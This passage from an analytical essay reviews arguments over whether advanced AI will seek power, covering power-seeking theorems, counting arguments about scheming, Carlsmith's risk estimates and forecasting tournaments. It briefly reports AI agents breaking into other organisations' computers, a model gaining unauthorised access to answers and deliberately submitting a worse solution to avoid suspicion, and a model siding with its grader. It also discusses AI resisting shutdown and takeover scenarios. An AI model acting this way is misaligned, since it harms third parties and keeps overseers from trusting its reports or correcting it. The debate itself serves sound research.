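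Advocates of AI safety can say that they expected things to go wrong in this way. An agent caused damage while doing an ordinary task, without a hundred-year plan or a hatred of people. Grace had also suggested that AI systems would rarely do anything shocking if they were only loosely goal-directed, but breaking into other organisations' computers is shocking.

Sceptics can reply that people noticed the break-ins and that the damage was nowhere near a catastrophe. Garfinkel's account of gradual progress predicts failures like these. The agents also did not gain lasting control over anything, so the incidents are much better evidence that AIs can behave in unintended ways than that they could overpower humanity.

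How reassuring this is depends on how many failures people miss. After searching for misaligned behaviour in AI agents, Anthropic warned that its estimates of how often each failure occurs should be treated with caution, because it had looked for failures and adapted the scenarios to particular models. That could make misbehaviour look more common than it is. But it also noted that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which could make misbehaviour look rarer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites a case in which one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

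## Does the usefulness of power mean that AI will seize it?

The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 were apparently not after power. But many advocates of AI safety expect more capable systems to seek it whatever their goals are, because power helps with almost anything. Nick Bostrom gave this idea, called instrumental convergence, its standard form in 2012. He wrote that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across many different goals and circumstances, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things.

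Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's statement in two and adds a third claim, which the argument for catastrophe also needs. Applied to power, the three claims are:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

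Thorstad accepts the first claim. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The second claim is harder to establish because it is about agents, and an agent can have many goals and refuse to sacrifice the rest for one of them. The third is harder still because it also depends on how much power agents want. Most people want some money, but far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the idea unappealing.

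The third claim may be stronger than advocates need, since one AI that sought control would be enough if it could succeed. But if AIs have no general tendency to seek power, advocates need some other reason to expect even one such AI. The bank example also relies on human scruples, and the two sides disagree about whether AI will have anything similar.

### The power-seeking theorem

Some researchers have dismissed the worry that AI will seek power as anthropomorphism. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to show that power-seeking follows from the structure of the situations an agent faces.

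A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), gives the simplest example. It reduces the video game Pac-Man to three endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. There are six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 points to these endings. Death is worth the most in two of them, and in the other four Pac-Man does best by avoiding the ghost.

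The general theorem is about an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate, γ, measures its patience: a reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now. F(s) is the set of all the futures open to the agent from state s, described by which states it would visit and how often. Suppose that F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), so that after relabelling some states, everything the agent could do from s′ has a counterpart from s. Turner and colleagues proved that

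Power(s, γ) ≥ Power(s′, γ) for most rearrangements of the rewards

"Most" here means that at least as many rearrangements make s more powerful than s′ as the reverse. Power is how well the agent could do from a state onwards, averaged over the rewards it might have. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 per step on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets 2/3, and one with three options gets 3/4. A second theorem extends the result from power to choices. If an agent must choose between two separate regions, entering the one with more options is the best choice under at least as many rearrangements as entering the other.

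In the main example, an agent starts between two rooms. It can enter either room or shut itself down, and it cannot undo its choice. The right-hand room has an entrance and two further states, and the agent can stay in either of those or move between them. The left-hand room is similar, except that the agent cannot stay put in one of the two further states, though it can leave and come back. So the right-hand room offers a copy of every option in the left-hand room and more, and both rooms offer more options than shutdown.

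Thorstad illustrates this with a list of rewards and two rearrangements of it, each of which swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for one other state.

| State | Original rewards | First swap | Second swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Start and both entrances | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Left-hand room | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Right-hand room | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |
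| Best choice for a patient agent | Shut down | Go right | Go left |

With the original rewards, the agent shuts down because this earns it 3 points at every step, more than it could get in either room. But shutdown is the single best choice for a very patient agent in only about one in five of the possible arrangements of these eight numbers.

Turner and colleagues concluded that patient agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", and conjectured that they would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their theorem assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice, which no real system does, but Turner and Tadepalli showed that a similar result holds without this assumption. Their result depends instead on whether changing some setting, such as the rewards, can redirect the agent from one ending to another.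 Even a Pac-Man that chose the ghost on a die roll of one and survived on any other roll would fit the pattern, but one that walked into the ghost whatever its settings would not.

### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but argues that it does not support the claim about catastrophe. His first challenge is that the theorem supports a different premise, that an AI would resist being shut down. That premise answers the objection that people could switch off an AI that was trying to take over, but it does not show that an AI would try to take over.

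The conjecture about resources would help to show that AI will seize power, but Turner and colleagues offered little argument for it. An AI could keep its options open without disempowering people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even close some options, because the AI would have fewer agents to interact with. In the theorem, power means only being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to save the whales.

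An advocate could reply that an AI will never be safe from shutdown while people are in charge, so it has to remove them. Thorstad agrees that this would fill the gap in the argument if AI systems reasoned this way. Even without a takeover attempt, an AI that resisted shutdown would be a serious problem, because developers would find it harder to correct its ordinary mistakes.

The second challenge replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By the same theorem, most rearrangements of the rewards then favour entering Dreamland.

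If the theorem predicts what AI will do, developers could solve the problem by telling AI about Dreamland. A defender might object that a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states are all much the same and treat them all together like shutdown. Thorstad sympathises with this objection, but if it is right, we cannot predict what the agent will do from the number of states, so we cannot infer much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

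Dreamland does not refute the older, informal reason to expect resistance to shutdown. The AI researcher Stuart Russell illustrated that reason with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A robot that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, however many states each contains. But this reason depends on what the robot wants, and the theorem was supposed to work without that information.

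Thorstad's third challenge is that we can't predict what a particular agent will do from facts about rearranged rewards. The agent in the first column of the table follows its own rewards, which favour shutdown. The argument may assume that slightly different training could easily have given it rewards that favour survival. Thorstad answers with the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with the two numbers swapped would be a villain, but Thorstad does not think he could easily have become that person, even with different parents and a different upbringing. If the options also include blackmail, at −150, and murder, at −500, three-quarters of all rearrangements favour a crime, but he is hardly any more likely to commit one.

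This is the most important of the three challenges because it applies to any theorem about most possible goals. How much it reassures us depends on whether training shapes an AI's values as reliably as a decent upbringing shapes a person's. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent AI would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But an AI might see this and not care about it, and the theorem can't settle the matter because it doesn't model training.

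Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to show that AI will seek power, though he does not claim to have shown that it won't. He also argues that their failure may make causes such as poverty and global health relatively more attractive.

### Aeroplane windows and overfitting

Garfinkel had raised a similar objection in his 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours. Most possible aeroplane designs have at least one window open in flight. If a plane has 100 windows, only one of about 10³⁰ combinations of open and shut windows has all of them shut. Yet nobody builds planes that fly with their windows open, because engineers do not pick designs at random.

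Reasoning from the number of possible designs is called a counting argument. According to *counting arguments in ai safety*, if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Engineers give us a strong reason to expect a safe aeroplane. But nobody writes an AI's goals in by hand, so developers have to rely on training to produce the goals they want, and they cannot check those goals as easily as they can check a window. Garfinkel's example shows that counting is not enough to predict a disaster, but it does not show that training is good at producing the goals developers want.

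The best-known dispute over such arguments is about scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reasoned that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high rewards, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because earning high rewards helps it achieve that goal later. By this reasoning, there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

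In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. A network "overfits" when it memorises its training examples and then fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to learn the general rule. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that give the right answer to all 992 has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong. By a counting argument, the network should have failed on new problems, but it learned to solve them.

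Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, agreed that one should not count functions, but said that his own arguments counted settings of a network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Settings are better to count because many of them can produce the same behaviour, and training is more likely to find behaviour that many settings produce. Turner, who had by then come to reject counting arguments, answered that nobody understands these settings well enough to say what share of them would lead to scheming.

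Another reader pointed out that overfitting was a real problem until people invented ways to avoid it. Someone who had worried about it beforehand would have been right, and nobody yet has a comparable solution for scheming.

Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said it would be very good news if all the arguments for scheming were bogus. He admitted that his argument was not rigorous but defended a "hazy" version of it. If all we know is that Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, we should think it fairly likely that he ate Chinese food. If we then learn that he also went golfing, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses, we should not change our minds much about the restaurant. Carlsmith argued that, in the same way, we can't tell from the fact that networks don't overfit whether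 they scheme.

Carlsmith agreed that evidence about which kinds of AI training favours could quickly outweigh any counting argument, and thought looking for it was more productive than debating the philosophy. One theory is that networks avoid overfitting because training favours simplicity. Some people argue that this preference for simplicity favours schemers, which can have simpler goals, but Carlsmith thought the extra reasoning needed for scheming probably outweighed that advantage.

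He also noted that two other arguments for expecting scheming do not rely simply on counting goals. An AI might pick up a long-term goal as a by-product of training and later realise that pleasing its trainers serves that goal. Or the smallest change to an AI's existing goals that would earn it the highest reward might be one that makes it a schemer.

Carlsmith's restaurant example justifies taking scheming seriously when we know very little. It doesn't give a precise probability, and it matters less with every experiment that shows what training does. Belrose and Pope's title is therefore a little too strong, but they are right that we can infer little about what training will produce from the number of possible schemers.

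### Turner's later view of his theorem

In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal explanation of the theorem, which uses mathematical models called Markov decision processes (MDPs). He called the post beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims, but "practically irrelevant to alignment".

His main reason is that the theorem treats the reward as the thing an agent wants. In modern training, the reward is a number that controls how strongly a program adjusts the network after each attempt. The adjustment makes the behaviour that earned the reward more likely, but the network may end up wanting something else, or nothing in particular. Turner later said that this confusion had led him to misdirect thousands of hours of his work on power-seeking theorems.

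He went further and argued that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that deliberately tries to maximise its reward. This claim has been harder to defend since Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more with its grader as training went on. But their finding does not restore support for the theorem's prediction, because a model trying to please its grader has one particular aim. We can ask directly whether power would serve that aim, without considering every possible rearrangement of it.

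Turner still thought that his follow-up with Tadepalli, which does not require agents to choose perfectly, had some chance of applying to realistic agents. He also remained worried about AI for other reasons, including people deliberately building agents and giving them large-scale projects, and governments misusing the technology.

### When does the usefulness of power predict behaviour?

The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave a more sympathetic answer in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney looks for a version of instrumental convergence that does not depend on the details of Turner's model.

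He imagines an agent that always chooses whatever has the highest expected value, but whose goals are random. Any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values rearranged among those outcomes. He leaves out only agents that don't care what happens. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes.

On these assumptions, a random agent tends to choose options that give it more power. If one option lets the agent do everything another allows and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and may accept some loss or risk to get it. Survival is usually such an option, because a surviving agent can still do nothing, as a destroyed agent would, or do something else.

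Real choices are rarely this simple, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets the agent raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. The table shows the expected value of each option for two agents.

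| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict an agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

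Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of the kind he describes would prefer anything else to it, and most would find near-absolute power almost as attractive, unless they had to give up a lot to get it or could expect to do very well without it. So instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI's behaviour if the AI has a good chance of dominating the world. In a world of many strong competitors, seeking power is risky and may mean giving up other things, such as a quiet life, so instrumental convergence may predict relatively little.

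Grace's doubts about whether AI could overpower humanity are therefore also relevant to its motives. If other AI systems and people with good tools can keep any single AI from getting close to control, that AI has less reason to try. Tarsney's result gives more support to advocates who expect one system to leap far ahead than to those who expect gradual progress.

Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any power from the others. But when agents want different things and refuse to give way, one agent's power at least partly limits another's.

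Tarsney partly answers Thorstad's first challenge by showing that a general preference for power follows from some reasonable assumptions. He does not answer the third. He acknowledges that he has given no reason to think that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe. But he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry us.

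### Can a chatbot's refusals show what AI wants?

Both sides therefore need to know more about the goals that real systems will have. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), notes that instrumental convergence could be true of most goals but irrelevant to the ones AI systems actually develop. Bales and colleagues make the same criticism of Gallow, whose sceptical results assume that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. They want any advocates who think that AI's goals will be close to arbitrary to explain why more clearly.

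The usual explanation for why an AI would seize power is that its training goes wrong. Thorstad describes a system that was rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry, and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Russell imagines a future version of this problem, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everybody tumours so that it can test more drugs.

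Thorstad accepts that training will produce some misaligned AI, but even an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would count as misaligned. A catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about whether it disempowers people, or one that wants something else so much that it would disempower them to get it. He thinks that the tomato and key examples depend on very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he called far from the best, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and said that its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

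The refusal is good evidence against the picture of AI as a machine that follows instructions literally because it can't work out what people want. It is also slight evidence that the model has decent goals, since the opposite answer would have alarmed us.

But it is weak evidence about what a superintelligent AI would do. OpenAI trains its chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and the right answer was obvious. The model also gave up nothing by refusing, because it wasn't actually trying to cure cancer and had no means of infecting anyone. As Jenner and Treutlein argued, an AI can also know what people want without caring about it. o3 showed a similar gap between words and actions when it broke its promises in Højmark and colleagues' study.

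A scheming model would also have given the same answer as a well-meaning one. Thorstad himself notes a page earlier that a system bent on disempowering humanity "would hardly serve its goals by telling us of its plans". GPT-4o was probably not capable of such a plan, so its refusal was probably not a trick, but we can learn less by asking more capable AIs. We would get better evidence by giving a model a real chance to gain power at other people's expense, with no sign that anyone was testing it, and watching what it did.

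## How much confidence can a long argument made by a small community earn?

Estimating the risk from AI as a single figure requires combining several uncertain steps. Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy. He considered AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands how gaining power would affect those plans. He broke the worry about such AI into six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

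| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build such AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the AI that people use seeks power and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
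| AI permanently takes power from almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave his lowest figures to the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expected it to be very hard to build AI that would never seek power, but developers only need AI that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. He also thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems unless the AI actively hid them. On the fifth, a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the end of human control, and the world might respond effectively after losses that large.

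He put little weight on the total. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and his most optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave a range of 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised the estimate to more than 10%. In a talk that March, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he explained that he had become more worried, especially about the second to fifth premises.

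### Does multiplying the steps understate the risk?

Nate Soares of MIRI thought that Carlsmith's original 5% was much too low, partly because it came from multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares argued that people like to sound reasonably uncertain about every step, and that six steps at about 50% each give 1.6%, whatever the subject. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders later tried to avoid the same problem in their AGI forecast.

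Soares called this the multi-stage fallacy. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had gone through the stages of Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination in this way and badly underestimated him. If Trump was an unusually good campaigner, he was likely to get through all the stages.

Soares also thought that Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of the wrong conditions. A risk model is conjunctive if disaster happens only when every condition holds, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares argued that the risk is disjunctive because survival needs many things to go right. Researchers have to solve alignment in time, the organisation that builds AGI has to tell real solutions from fake ones, nobody can leak the technology to someone reckless, and governments must not get in the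 way. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes at more than 90%.

He illustrated how much the choice of list matters by supposing that humanity can survive only with 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research community. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put humanity's chance of survival at only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without one of the three. If they had an even chance of surviving when one or more were missing, for example, the total would rise to 61%. Listing what must go right is therefore no less prone to error than listing what must go wrong.

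A commenter on Soares's post noticed that it left out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. An advocate of Soares's view replied that human intelligence is poor by any objective standard, since hardly anyone can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head. Grace found the omitted premise the weakest step, and a model that treats it as certain will give a high estimate of the risk.

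Carlsmith accepted that adding steps can lower an estimate, but he thought that some predictions do require several things to happen together. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it would be a mistake not to multiply the probabilities. An AI catastrophe also requires at least two separate things, because AI has to arrive and people then have to lose control of it.

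The two men's figures suggest that the number of steps matters less than Soares feared. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, although he admitted that he was used to his earlier numbers by then. Soares got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. They differ mostly because Soares thinks each step is close to certain. The lowest of his six figures is 85%, for such AI arriving by 2070.

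Eli Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith asked whether humanity would avoid a catastrophe, but Lifland thought he should have asked whether it would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, because a world that gets to 2070 without a disaster may still be in danger.

In his 2023 essay, Nuño Sempere wrote that when an argument broken into steps gives a low probability, either the method is biased or the event really does require several things to happen. He gave both readings some weight but leaned towards the second. He complained that people around him treated Soares's objection as having "debunked" such estimates. A commenter who wrote a long rebuttal still agreed that "debunked" was too strong, and that one has to look at the problem itself to see how many separate steps it involves.

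But giving weight to both readings does not guarantee a low estimate. Someone who split their confidence equally between Carlsmith's original 5% and Soares's 77% would arrive at 41%. To reach 10%, they would have to give Soares's figure a weight of only about 7%. Sempere's scepticism therefore depends more on his other doubts.

### Sempere's doubts about the concepts

Sempere distrusts the concepts people use to describe the risk. MIRI and others began developing them in the 2000s, before deep learning, the training of large neural networks that produced today's AI. The arguments that influenced him most seemed to be about other systems, such as AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfect reasoner, and a much stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that searched for its own rules of thumb. Imagining such machines is a good way to think of things that could go wrong, but it does not show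 that they will.

He listed several fears that might not apply to AI in the near future, including alien values, a boundless desire for world domination, patient deception and self-improvement. He thought some of them would probably carry over to deep learning but did not know which, so he lowered his estimate. The long rebuttal argued instead that deep learning makes doom more likely, because developers cannot see how their systems reason and have few ways to control it. It added that harmless current systems would give people more time but would not stop anyone from building dangerous ones later.

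By late 2026, at least one fear on the list looks less dated. The Claude Mythos model that submitted a worse solution to avoid suspicion was hiding something from its overseers, though for a very minor purpose. But most AI systems still lack the stable goals that long-term deception requires, so Sempere's question about which of the old fears apply is still worth asking.

Sempere also objects to arguments about what happens "in the limit". One such argument is that an arbitrarily intelligent system would be very dangerous and AI keeps improving, so AI will at some point become dangerous. He agrees but doesn't think we can infer much from this about the next few decades. The same dangers may appear earlier in weaker forms, and even if we could forecast exactly when AI will surpass people, we would not know from that alone when those dangers would become extreme. Grace suspected that people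 similarly assume any force that isn't zero must be enormous, for example by going from "there is pressure to build agents" to "there will very soon be perfect agents".

AGI might also matter less than people expect. Sempere imagines the world adapting to AGI as it did to electricity and the internet. The rebuttal is that the ability to do science is nothing like a steam engine, so earlier technologies are a poor guide.

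Sempere's best illustration of reasoning with imperfect concepts is a tax on the value of land, which some people want to be governments' only source of revenue. The amount of land is fixed and its value doesn't depend on what the owner does, so in theory the tax distorts nobody's decisions. The logic looks sound, but someone has to measure what the land would be worth without the buildings on it, and that may bring the distortions back. Sempere thinks an argument about AI 30 years from now could easily contain a similar flaw.

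He therefore separates the probability that a model gives from what one should believe overall. In symbols, if m is the chance that the model is roughly right,

P(doom) = m × P(doom if the model is right) + (1 − m) × P(doom if it is wrong)

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of doom, you think it has an even chance of being right, and you would put the risk at 5% if it were wrong. Your overall estimate should be 42.5%. This correction lowers high estimates, but it also raises very low ones. If the model gives 1% and you would put the risk at 20% if it were wrong, your estimate should rise to 10.5%.

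Sempere put the chance of doom at around 10% and the chance that people could build power-seeking AI of Carlsmith's kind by 2070 at around 40%. If nearly all of the danger comes from such AI, these figures imply about a 25% chance of doom once people can build it, compared with 8% on Carlsmith's original figures. So Sempere was sceptical about how soon such AI would arrive, but more pessimistic than Carlsmith had been in 2021 about what would happen once it did. AI's progress since 2023 has made his 40% look low.

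He mainly objected to near-certainty. He mentions meeting someone at a social event who put the chance of doom by 2070 at 96%, despite having done badly on a test for overconfidence. He thought the difference between such estimates and his own mattered little in practice, except that it made him keener on measures such as bunkers, which protect against many kinds of disaster.

### Why the written debate looks one-sided

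Even someone who has read everything on AI risk may have a distorted picture, because believers wrote most of it. Sempere quotes fellow members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who compared this to Christian apologetics. Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics. The defenders have an answer to every common objection and sincerely feel they are winning the argument.

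People who find the case for AI risk absurd mostly go on to work on other things. They include neuroscientists who doubt that larger networks will produce human abilities, engineers who see slow progress in their own work, and policy experts who expect things to be fine by default. If one of them had to explain their doubts on the spot, the explanation would probably be weak, and an advocate would have a rebuttal ready. After years of work on the question, the same person might produce a much better argument. Most of the sceptics Trötzmüller interviewed had spent no more than 50 hours on the subject.

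Suppose that 1,000 people hear the argument and only 100 are convinced. If one in ten of the convinced writes about it, but only one in 450 of the others does, a newcomer will find ten authors in favour and two against, even though nine out of ten people who heard the argument were not convinced.

The same thing happens with true beliefs. One of the forecasters recalled a website full of detailed answers to creationists, written by people who were right about evolution. So although selection means we should not be very impressed when advocates seem to be winning the argument, it doesn't show that the case for AI risk is wrong.

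According to the rebuttal, the effect is weak in this case. Effective altruists look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do, and after so many years of debate a newcomer is unlikely to find a major consideration that everyone has missed. There is also social pressure in the other direction, because most people think worrying about an AI takeover is weird. The forecasters' partial answer was that the best-known dissenters within the field, such as Garfinkel, still think AI is a very big deal, which suggests that people with stronger doubts had already left.

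Carlsmith acknowledged that his friends and colleagues were "heavily selected" for worrying about AI, and that he was too. He tried to allow for this in his estimates but found it difficult. Sempere predicted that the community would easily put several weeks into answering an essay he had written in a few days.

He was also uneasy about how some people came to believe in the risk. He drew on personal experience, mainly of ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) organised until 2019. He said that taking people away from their normal lives for long periods made them unusually open to strange ideas, true or false. He also quoted a co-founder who had left CFAR as saying that its workshops had a partly hidden aim of making people afraid of AI and perhaps recruiting them to projects like MIRI's.

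The rebuttal came from someone who had attended two CFAR workshops, in 2013 and 2018, and thought neither was dishonest. An ESPR instructor told Sempere that the camp had separated from CFAR and tried to fix these problems. Sempere did not expect his experience to generalise. If he is right about the camp, donors have a reason to discount the opinions of people who were persuaded there, but those people are a small part of the movement.

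In the interview that 80,000 Hours released in 2020, Garfinkel concluded that the written arguments were too thin for the amount of money and the number of careers that depended on them. He still wanted people to work on AI, but thought the movement should have examined its reasons much more carefully. Elsewhere, he warned that if effective altruists had only recently noticed serious problems with the classic arguments, they should worry about how well they could judge the new ones.

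This complaint is somewhat weaker now. Garfinkel recorded the interview about a year before its release, as he mentioned when he took questions about it. Carlsmith published his much longer treatment in 2021, after getting comments from Garfinkel and Grace. He tried not to rely on a sudden leap in AI's abilities or on perfect utility maximisers, which critics had attacked. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) then reviewed the evidence for a set of claims close to his premises. The arguments are no longer thin, but most of the people who wrote and checked them came from the same small community.

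### What happened when sceptics and worried experts compared forecasts?

One way round this problem is to pay capable people with no prior interest in AI to study the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute did something like this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

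According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Debate did little to bring their estimates closer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller, more intensive study that the institute ran next, in April and May 2023. For eight weeks, 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts read background material, argued online and by video call, and looked for questions whose answers would change each other's minds. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The table gives each group's median answers.

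| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

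The sceptics were as confident as the worried experts that powerful AI would arrive this century, but thought people would stay in charge for about 400 years longer. They also expected the world to change slowly, and thought even an advanced AI would find it hard to kill everyone. The worried experts started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out.

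The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasises this agreement, but the question also covered large falls in population and very low well-being, so the sceptics' 30% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction alone.

The study is good evidence that the disagreement does not come from a lack of time or effort, since the sceptics put in more than twice as many hours as the worried experts. The institute also found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried experts' first point, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares made the same point against Carlsmith, so the sceptics may have missed the part of the case that makes high estimates seem reasonable.

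The study is weaker evidence about who is right. Open Philanthropy paid for it, and Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists recommended the worried experts, so we can't infer from their 20% estimate what AI experts in general believe. The sceptics may have had biases of their own, but another commenter thought they had less at stake. A superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%, while people in AI safety have a motive to believe they are right because it would make them among the most important people in history.

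The worried experts also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute expected the answer to one such question to close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups.

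The break-ins of 2026 are closer to the evidence the sceptics had asked for than anything they could have seen in 2023. But breaking into another organisation's computers is easier for an AI than surviving on its own while people try to shut it down, so a sceptic could reasonably raise their estimate a little and still keep it far below 20%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks the 2022 tournament's short-term forecasts on 38 questions, across all subjects, that had answers by mid-2025. It finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Both groups did worse on AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that both underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters were further off.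 According to Longterm Wiki, experts had on average given a 24.6% probability to the AI results that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%.

The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would advance. This counts against their very low estimates of the risk, because they may have underestimated its dangers too. But it doesn't show that the highest estimates are right. The experts who predicted AI's progress better had put the chance of extinction at only 3%, and even they had not expected AI to advance so fast.

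### Does being right about AI's progress make the community right about catastrophe?

The best reply to these doubts about the community is its record. Dylan Matthews, who left that 2015 conference worried that AI was displacing global poverty, wrote in 2026 that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. In the summer of 2015, OpenAI had not been founded, and nobody had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. People he met at the conference bet their careers on a technology that did not yet exist. One of them, Chris Olah, more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks, and another, Amanda Askell, later shaped the personality of Anthropic's Claude models.

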